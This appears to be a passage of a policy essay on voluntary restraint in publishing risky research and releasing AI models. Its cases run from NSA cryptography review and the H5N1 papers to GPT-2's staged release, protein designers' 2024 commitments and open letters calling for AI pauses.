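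A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's chief lawyer then looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under the trial scheme they recommended in 1981, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any proposed changes as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result.

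By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how those two cases ended. The field then had only a few dozen researchers, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so a sizeable share of the researchers seem to have taken part.

They gave up little by doing so. About 96% of the papers drew no objection, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending its cryptography results to the NSA for comment. This was a shallow agreement, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. It was also less voluntary than it looked. The government had recently shown that it could impose secrecy orders, and in December 1980 the National Science Foundation had required one grantee to let it review potentially classifiable results, a review that could delay publication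 by up to 60 days.

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the scheme. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a paper with a major breakthrough might reach print before anyone stopped it, because authors submitted to the agency and the journal at the same time, and that this would become more likely as more researchers entered the field.

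### Journal editors and the bird flu papers

After the anthrax letters of 2001, critics asked why biology journals were publishing work that terrorists might use, such as a 2002 paper on building poliovirus from scratch. In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals issued a joint statement. They wrote that if an editor concluded a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, but a journal cannot do both when the methods are the dangerous part.

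The editors set up no common register, so there is no full count of the papers they altered or refused. Two cases from 2005 suggest that journals usually published papers even when they raised serious concerns. After US health officials objected to a paper on poisoning the milk supply, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed it for about a month, then published it. *Science* published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus after a new US biosecurity advisory board approved it.

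The same board went further in December 2011, when it advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings of two H5N1 bird flu studies without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The board's advice was not binding, but the journals delayed the papers while they considered how to respond.

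The plan depended on a system for giving the missing details to researchers and health officials who needed them, but nobody built one in time. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza experts, favoured publishing both papers in full. In March the US board looked at revised versions, which still included the methods, and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, about four months after the board first objected. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the objection, once the Dutch government had granted an export licence.

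On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. Like the scientists who called for the 1974 pause before Asilomar, they were leaders in the field giving up some of their own experiments. Sixty days proved too short for governments to agree on safety rules, so the scientists extended the pause until 23 January 2013. Even then, those in the United States or with US funding had to wait for new government rules.

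The pause therefore delayed experiments for about twice as long as the dispute delayed the papers. One reason may be that the scientists could stop their work on their own. To remove the methods from a paper, they needed journals and governments to agree on who could still see the methods. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference in September 2011, so it was late to withhold the main finding.

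### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-2, an AI model that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, impersonation and spam. The larger versions had more parameters, or weights, which usually made their writing more convincing. OpenAI released them later, in steps.

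| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Described the largest model but withheld it |
| May | 355 million | Published samples from larger versions and a basic tool for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | Reported that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Reported no strong evidence of misuse |

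*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models (2019)*, OpenAI's report on the experiment, says that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the unreleased full model so that they could help study these effects. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* later described the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

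OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up, and 6.91 for the largest. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no cases of it.

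This does not show that the delay prevented any harm. Criminals may have had little use for a model that often became incoherent, or they may have used it unnoticed. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers produced useful studies during the delay, but they did not solve the problem of detection. In August OpenAI had estimated that a reliable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the one it released in November caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

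Others caught up before the staged release ended. On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had by then withheld its model of that size for about six months, and it waited another eleven weeks to release it. By the time it did, other developers had released even larger models. This last delay shows that OpenAI kept its word, but it can hardly have protected anyone. OpenAI wrote that it had followed its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

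Some laboratories did copy the practice. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model it had built for conversation. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their model for writing and detecting fake news. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This comparison suggests that AI21 chose what to release by looking at what others had released, so it is better evidence of influence than the similar timing.

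The Allen Institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the experiment, arguing that if researchers ever built far more powerful AI, they would need past examples of how to handle it, and somebody had to create them.

### What became of staged release by 2026

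A developer that runs its own staged release chooses who gets early access, so outside testers may avoid publishing unflattering results for fear of losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

Developers now mostly stage access to one model instead of releasing successively larger versions. Some host a model first and release its weights later, as Stability AI had planned to do with Stable Diffusion. Moonshot, a Chinese company, put its model Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quotes the company's promise to release the full weights by 4 November, which it kept. The twelve-day gap was as long as the one before Stable Diffusion's weights leaked. Solaiman estimated that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes weeks, months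 or sometimes years, so twelve days leaves little time to find a problem. Moonshot also set the deadline in advance, which suggests that the release did not depend on what it learned during those twelve days.

Other developers never publish the weights of their best models, and some restrict access to models with strong cyber abilities. They have also begun to delay publishing discoveries made by unreleased models. The clearest examples come from cryptography, where the NSA once asked to see papers before publication.

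In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers what an internal version of its Claude model had found about lattice problems, the mathematical puzzles behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The company also informed the US government, and published four papers on 30 November. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the standards, while the other three support their security. A group of independent cryptographers found no practical break, because the new attack would need more computing than known attacks. The delay lasted weeks, gave outside experts time to check the work, and ended in full publication.

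Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping a second set of findings secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They have told the government but are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. US agencies had already announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

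Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that, without this information, people online feared that widely used encryption had collapsed and that banks had only days or weeks. Secrecy had also caused trouble with the lattice papers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that the very appearance of the cryptographers' review group fed the rumours, although the group existed to give calm advice. Flyorov's inference in 1942 was better founded, but in both cases people learned from the secrecy that there was something to find.

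### How long can a developer stay ahead?

A common explanation for these cases is that withholding works while few groups can reproduce the result. The number of groups does matter, but so does their willingness to keep quiet. Suppose each group that could publish a secret has a 90% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. Two groups would then keep it 81% of the time, six groups 53% and twenty groups 12%. If two groups each had only a 50% chance of keeping it, they would succeed 25% of the time, less often than the six groups at 90%.

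The fission case fits this second point better than the first. Having few capable groups helps, but it was not enough in early 1939, when only the Columbia and Paris groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment and the secret still got out. Joliot's team thought silence was pointless because they believed scientists everywhere were working on the experiment. The 1940 review held across several universities because the war had made physicists willing to cooperate. Even skilled groups could not always reproduce a result, as the German mistake about carbon shows.

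GPT-2 fits the common explanation better. Several groups could build the model within months, at least one wanted to publish it, and OpenAI had no way to stop them. For today's models, withholding can last roughly as long as open-weight developers take to catch up. Once a comparable model's weights are public, a company can no longer control who has that level of ability by withholding its own.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, using an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It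 grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so "about three months" describes the lag on 3 December rather than a steady gap.

Earlier lags show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release in December 2026.

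Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, although another of its estimates is three. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

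The lag can also understate or overstate how long a secret would last. Raschka counts from the day a proprietary model became public, but laboratories may have reached the same score earlier in private, so a company that never releases a model may stay ahead for longer than three months. However, rivals with closed models may catch up before anyone can download an equivalent. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, so at least two companies could already make such discoveries before either disclosed them.

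Three months could be enough for a company to fix a flaw in its own software, but replacing encryption takes far longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new standards in the first half of 2027. If a freely available model could find the same weaknesses 93 days after their statement, that would be in early March, possibly before they had finished. This date is a rough guide, because the companies used unreleased models and a model with a similar score on general tests might not make the same discovery. According to Matishak and Martin, the US government has given its agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to the new methods for protecting keys, and until 2035 to finish the whole move. Even the longest estimated lag, ten months, would end years before these deadlines.

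## Commitments by protein designers and the release of biological AI models

Scientists use AI models to design new proteins for medicines, vaccines and industrial chemistry. Some of these models could also help someone design a harmful protein. In March 2024, protein designers published a statement on how they would develop and share such tools. They promised to look for risks in their software and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Unlike the biologists who called for the 1974 pause before Asilomar, they did not agree to stop any particular experiment.

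### The Seattle summit and the signers

The statement grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in Seattle on 25 October 2023. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, academics met people from companies, charities and government, including the White House science office, and the institute agreed to help write voluntary guidelines. Days later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the White House promised stronger standards for screening synthetic DNA. The scientists wrote their promises while the government was preparing rules on the same subject, which makes the effect of the promises harder to isolate.

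More than 90 researchers had signed the statement when its organisers unveiled it at a Boston conference on 8 March 2024, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). About a week later, Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, reported 154 signers from 28 countries in *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* says that over 170 scientists who lead research teams signed in 2024, and the list had 186 names by April 2025. These counts may not all measure the same thing, because the 154 included the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the former White House official Raj Panjabi, whom the 2025 list calls supporters rather than signatories.

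The signers include the institute's director, David Baker, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. They signed as individuals, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* notes that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's institution. A signer who works for a company may have promised something that only the company can deliver. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes the AlphaFold models, were not among the early signers. When GeekWire asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to Google's AI principles and the company's consultation before it released AlphaFold. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025.

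### Ten commitments, and which of them anyone could check

The statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), suggests ways to carry out each of its ten commitments but lets signers choose what suits them.

| | What the signer promises | Could an outsider check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | To do research that benefits society and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | No, because people can disagree about what is likely |
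| 2 | To support preparation for disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Partly, but there is no minimum |
| 3 | To buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry screening standards | Yes, with purchase records |
| 4 | To support better DNA screening | Partly, from published work |
| 5 | To keep evaluating their own design software and reduce any meaningful risks | Only if the developer publishes the evaluation |
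| 6 | To support better methods of evaluation | Partly, from published work |
| 7 | To review the field's abilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Whether meetings happen, but not what people say there |
| 8 | To report concerning research practices | Rarely, since nobody knows how many reports a signer should have made |
| 9 | To communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Yes, by reading what they publish with their software |
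| 10 | To revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Revisions, yes; conversations with newcomers, no |

The first commitment may be the easiest to keep, even though it sounds the most demanding, because signers judge for themselves what is likely to cause harm. In August 2026, for example, scientists at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published a study in which they used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that the work raised hopes for medicine and fears that someone might use the technology to invent dangerous pathogens. One signer could reasonably consider such research beneficial while another thought it enabled misuse.

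The fifth commitment matters most for release practice. It suggests that signers evaluate a system before release, resolve any meaningful risks, and limit the release if they cannot. The statement does not define "meaningful", and signers are to start from openness and never overstate risks as an excuse for limiting open science. Developers also evaluate their own systems, so those who do not look hard for risks will find fewer reasons to restrict a model. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the statement but found it "relatively short on concrete actions".

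The statement says that the community will keep re-evaluating how its members carry out the commitments, but it names nobody to do this and does not ask signers to report on their progress. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a follow-up workshop that brought together scientists, officials and people from industry in Washington, DC, in January 2025. The workshop opened with a presentation of the statement, and one of its four sessions covered how to implement commitments on responsible AI. The meeting is some evidence that signers were keeping the seventh commitment.

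That June, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025) published the workshop's recommendations in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. They wanted scientists, officials and funders to make DNA screening work on AI-designed sequences, assess the risks and benefits of design tools, and set up forums for scientists and policymakers to keep talking. All of this is future work and would not show whether the signers had kept their 2024 promises.

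### Screening at the DNA suppliers

A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Researchers usually start by ordering DNA that encodes the protein, and the supplier can refuse the order. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the safety of biological models depends mostly on outside controls like this, because the models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

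A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with known sequences of concern, such as those from dangerous pathogens. Many scientists have good reasons to study pathogens, so the supplier also checks whether the customer is legitimate. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from a US engineering biology consortium, traces these efforts to a voluntary scheme that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced in 2009. The US health department issued guidance in 2010. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) describes its members as the world's leading gene synthesis companies. Their shared protocol covers checking sequences, vetting customers and handling the data.

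Suppliers had good reason to act. In 2006 a Guardian reporter managed to order parts of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Assembling a working virus from them would have been far harder, but the order exposed a lack of regulation in the industry.

Since leading suppliers had adopted the scheme well before 2024, many signers could probably keep the third commitment by ordering from the same company as before. The government was also about to require much the same thing, since funding agencies would make researchers buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the federal screening framework. The Center for Health Security's *For Customers* says buyers can look for this declaration on a supplier's website, and points them to a list of suppliers that have made it. However, the framework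 rested on Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the center's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* notes.

A weaker federal rule would make the pledge easier to test. If signers kept buying from suppliers that screen while other researchers moved to suppliers that do not, the pledge would be a plausible reason for the difference. But the test would need purchase records, because outsiders can know which suppliers screen without knowing which ones a particular laboratory uses.

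AI worsens a weakness in the screening itself. Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* that a check based on similarity could miss an AI-designed protein that works like a known toxin but has a very different sequence. Signers have worked on this problem, in line with the fourth commitment. Horvitz and his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann, also a signer, worked with staff of DNA suppliers and other organisations to write *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which covers what such screening can and cannot do.

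This is good evidence of compliance, but weaker evidence that the pledge had an effect, because some signers already wanted better screening. In January 2024, two months before the statement, Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed storing the DNA sequences of artificial proteins for screening (Hunter, 2024, *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*). Baker's institute now calls for screening and logging all synthetic DNA. Others, including those who signed GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, want Congress to make screening mandatory in the United States. A law would also apply to suppliers and customers who have made no pledge.

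### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

Some developers have also restricted what their models learn. In June 2024, less than four months after the statement, EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3, a model that generates proteins. It published the weights of a small, 1.4-billion-parameter version for non-commercial use and offered larger versions, with up to 98 billion parameters, through hosted services. EvolutionaryScale says it removed data related to viruses from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

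EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement said that the scientists behind the ESM models were among the statement's more than 160 signatories, and it directed readers to the statement's website (EvolutionaryScale (2024)). EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* presents the company's own framework for responsible development. The framework cites Asilomar and newer principles from researchers in biological design, and one of its four tenets repeats the statement's ninth commitment word for word. The statement therefore very probably influenced what the company wrote about safety.

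Whether it influenced the model is less certain. In April 2023, before the Seattle summit, the founders left Meta to build ESM3, and the company has not published a dated record of when it decided to exclude viral data. None of the ten commitments mentions removing training data, although this is one way to reduce risk before release. EvolutionaryScale also had a commercial reason to keep its largest model on hosted services, because it was seeking drug companies as customers.

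The team's later work suggests that this commercial reason mattered. Alexander Rives, the company's chief scientist and a signer of the statement, moved with the team to Biohub, a non-profit. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub released new ESM models as open source in June 2026. Rives had signed the statement before both releases, so the change of employer explains the greater openness better than the pledge does.

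Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, works with DNA instead of proteins and was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all the main branches of life. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says that the scientists left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and made sure the model would not give useful answers about them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as its developers intended. Arc otherwise released the model openly, and Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* describes it as the largest fully open biological AI model.

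There is less evidence of a link between Evo 2 and the statement. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute signed the statement, but Arc's announcement credits Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, and members of her laboratory for help with responsible development. The first Evo model, which became public in February 2024, before the statement was finished, had already excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Its developers may have heard the idea in the discussions that followed the Seattle summit.

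Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that excluding data from pretraining provides moderately effective but not durable protection (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

### How many biological models carry safeguards?

ESM3 and Evo 2 are unusual in having safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) surveyed more than 360 biological models for Epoch AI and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguard, such as filtered training data, risk evaluations or limits on access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024.

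| Share of models in the 2026 survey | |
| --- | --- |
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, leading general-purpose language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Risk-related tests | 2.3% |
| Open weights | 23% |
| Access only through a programming interface | 3.8% |

General-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Without them, the 1.4% is about 17 models, about six of which filtered their training data. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise finds almost no safeguards on openly available protein design tools when it compares them with language models.

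These surveys show that safeguards had not become the norm in the wider field nearly two years after the statement. They do not measure the statement's effect, because they do not separate signers from everyone else. Universities produced most of the models in the 2026 survey, and fewer than 200 people had signed the statement by April 2025. The surveys also cover different sets of models, so the difference between "fewer than 3%" and 3.2% does not show a trend.

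A low share could also be reasonable. The statement asks signers to restrict a model only when they find a meaningful risk that they cannot resolve, and many biological models may pose no such risk. *Protein Set Transformer*, for example, is a model trained on viral proteins. Its developers considered how people might misuse it and judged the risk low, partly because very few of the viruses in its training data infect humans, and they published this reasoning with the model. A signer who did the same would keep the fifth and ninth commitments without restricting the model.

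The figures on assessment are therefore more worrying than those on safeguards. Only about 3% of the models came with a documented risk assessment or risk-related test. Some developers may have assessed their models privately, but then nobody else can examine their judgment that a model is safe to release.

Some of those judgments would be difficult. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading biological tools that rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apparently drawing on the same assessment, adds that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. If so, developers have released some of the tools of highest concern in a form they cannot withdraw.

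### AlphaFold 3 and the demand for openness

The best-known dispute over access to a biological model concerned whether its developer had withheld too much. On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, had developed the model but did not release its code. Other scientists could use it only through a website, which limited each user's daily predictions and barred commercial use.

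There was a safety argument for these limits, but they also protected Isomorphic's commercial advantage. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts on the AlphaFold models' capabilities and potential misuse, according to *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), a collection of developers' statements on biological risk. The website also blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, a restriction a developer cannot enforce once people run a model on their own computers.

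In an open letter to *Nature* signed by more than a thousand people, scientists protested that researchers could not properly test the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims or build on them without the code. Within days DeepMind said it would release the model for academic use within six months, and it published the code on 11 November 2024. It gave the trained weights only to academics who applied for them, so access was looser than before but still restricted.

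DeepMind might have eventually released the code even without the letter, as it had for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. But it published the paper without the code and promised a release date only after the protest, so the letter probably changed at least the timing. The evidence that the letter affected a release is stronger than any evidence that the protein designers' statement did.

The letter had several advantages over the statement. It asked one company for one visible act, so anyone could tell whether DeepMind had complied, whereas the statement asks many people to exercise judgment, mostly in private. The protesters could also appeal to *Nature*'s existing rule that authors should normally share the code behind their results. And they were the scientists whose use and praise of AlphaFold had helped make DeepMind's reputation in biology.

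DeepMind also gave up fairly little by agreeing, because it kept commercial users out and other groups were already building similar models, such as Chai-1, which appeared that September.

People who want a model withheld are rarely as motivated as those who want it released. Scientists who cannot run AlphaFold 3 know what they are missing, but nobody can tell whether a restriction has protected them from an attack.

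DeepMind still restricted at least one model after the protest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company allows only selected researchers to use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. Vinicius Zambaldi, who helped build AlphaProteo, is one of two DeepMind researchers who signed the statement. The restriction is consistent with the pledge, but it would also make sense if DeepMind were simply protecting a valuable product.

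### The case for leaving current tools open

Protein designers who oppose restrictions on current tools can cite the statement, which says that the benefits of today's protein design technology far outweigh the potential for harm and that sharing scientific methods openly is worth the risk. DailyAI reported that LeCun, when announcing his support, wrote that governments should control the machines that make proteins, "not the AI research itself".

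Members of the Rosetta Commons community set out a fuller case in January 2025, in a comment to the US AI Safety Institute, though not as the network's official position. They wanted the government to prioritise DNA synthesis, because a design can only cause harm if someone makes the molecule (summarised in Rosetta Commons, 2025). They also said there was little empirical evidence about the risks of computer-based research, and that badly designed policies could burden useful work. The full comment, *Response to NIST Request for Information* (Rosetta Commons, 2025), lists cures for disease, sustainable energy and less pollution among the possible benefits.

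The argument for screening DNA synthesis orders is strong where screening works, because suppliers can check for harmful designs whatever software produced them, and scientists remain free to share their tools. However, screening is voluntary and may miss unfamiliar designs, so relying on it alone is risky. It also leaves most of the work of prevention to suppliers, while developers who promised to be responsible can go on releasing models much as before.

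Those who favour openness take the lack of evidence as a reason not to impose restrictions. It is also a reason to test models before releasing them. Tool developers are well placed to produce the missing evidence, and signers have promised to evaluate their own software. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof until that evidence exists.

Some safeguards might let developers avoid choosing between open and closed tools. NTI has built a prototype that screens requests to a protein design tool. It flags a request if the new protein is meant to bind to a human protein and interfering with that human protein could be harmful. NTI suggests combining it with programmes that give trusted users more access. Developers could add such a check to a hosted tool fairly easily, but anyone running an open copy could leave it out.

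The Rosetta Commons members also warned that even non-binding government guidance can have far-reaching effects through the incentives and precedents it creates. If they are right, official guidance that funders take seriously could have more effect on what biologists release than a statement the biologists wrote themselves.

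## Open letters that ask AI companies to hold back

People who sign open letters to AI companies are usually asking others to stop, since most of them have no model of their own to withhold. The biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA research in 1974, by contrast, could stop their own experiments. Signers of AI letters need help from people who can put pressure on the company: staff who might refuse the work, customers who might leave, journalists who affect its reputation, or lawmakers who could force it to act.

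Open letters can get the quickest results when a company's own staff sign them. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, and within months Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. The signers of the AlphaFold 3 letter had similar leverage because they were the scientists who used the model. Most signers of the best-known letters on AI safety lacked such leverage, and they asked for much more.

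### The six-month pause of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Under the proposal, laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

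More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few DeepMind employees. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The signers also included Elon Musk, who had registered xAI earlier that month, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Neither company had a language model close to GPT-4, so a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 would have restricted them little and given them time to catch up. Both companies released weaker models later that year, which the letter allowed.

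Some critics thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, declined to sign and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Others, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought the letter exaggerated what AI systems could do and drew attention away from harms those systems were already causing.

The leading companies kept working through the six months.

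| Developer | Released, late March to late September 2023 | In training or planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 for all paying developers, a ChatGPT phone app and a version for businesses | Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April that it was not training GPT-5 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Gemini, which was in training by May and came out in December |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Reportedly told investors it planned a model ten times as capable as any then available |
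| Meta | Llama 2, with open weights | Reportedly planned to start training a rival to GPT-4 in 2024 |

None of these releases was clearly stronger than GPT-4, but that doesn't show that the companies paused, because the letter was about training and Google was training Gemini. When Google announced the model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Altman said the company would not train GPT-5 for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues. Nearly three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so six months without training a successor would not have been unusual. No company has published a dated record of postponing a training run because of the letter. The letter probably had close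 to no direct effect on training and releases.

### Extinction risk and superintelligence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed.

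The sentence asked for no specific action. A company could sign it and release a stronger model the next day without breaking its word, and Anthropic released Claude 2 six weeks later. The signatures did make it harder for officials to dismiss the worry as coming from people who did not understand the technology. Sceptics replied that the warning also advertised how powerful the companies' products were.

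In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. It wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

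Google and Anthropic both released new flagship models within five weeks of the statement. Neither model was superintelligent, so the releases are weak evidence of whether the companies heeded it. Companies' stated aims are more informative. On 6 November, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called humanist superintelligence, and OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. OpenAI's position is weaker than what the statement demanded, since a company could develop such a system first and work out how to control it before deployment.

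Of these three texts, the company heads signed only the one that required nothing of them, as Downs and colleagues' work on treaties would predict.

### Did the letters work through public debate?

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian in September 2023 that he had not expected the companies to stop. He had wanted to make it respectable to voice fears people were keeping to themselves, and he thought the letter had done more than he expected. He cited as evidence US Senate hearings with technology executives and the AI safety summit Britain was about to host.

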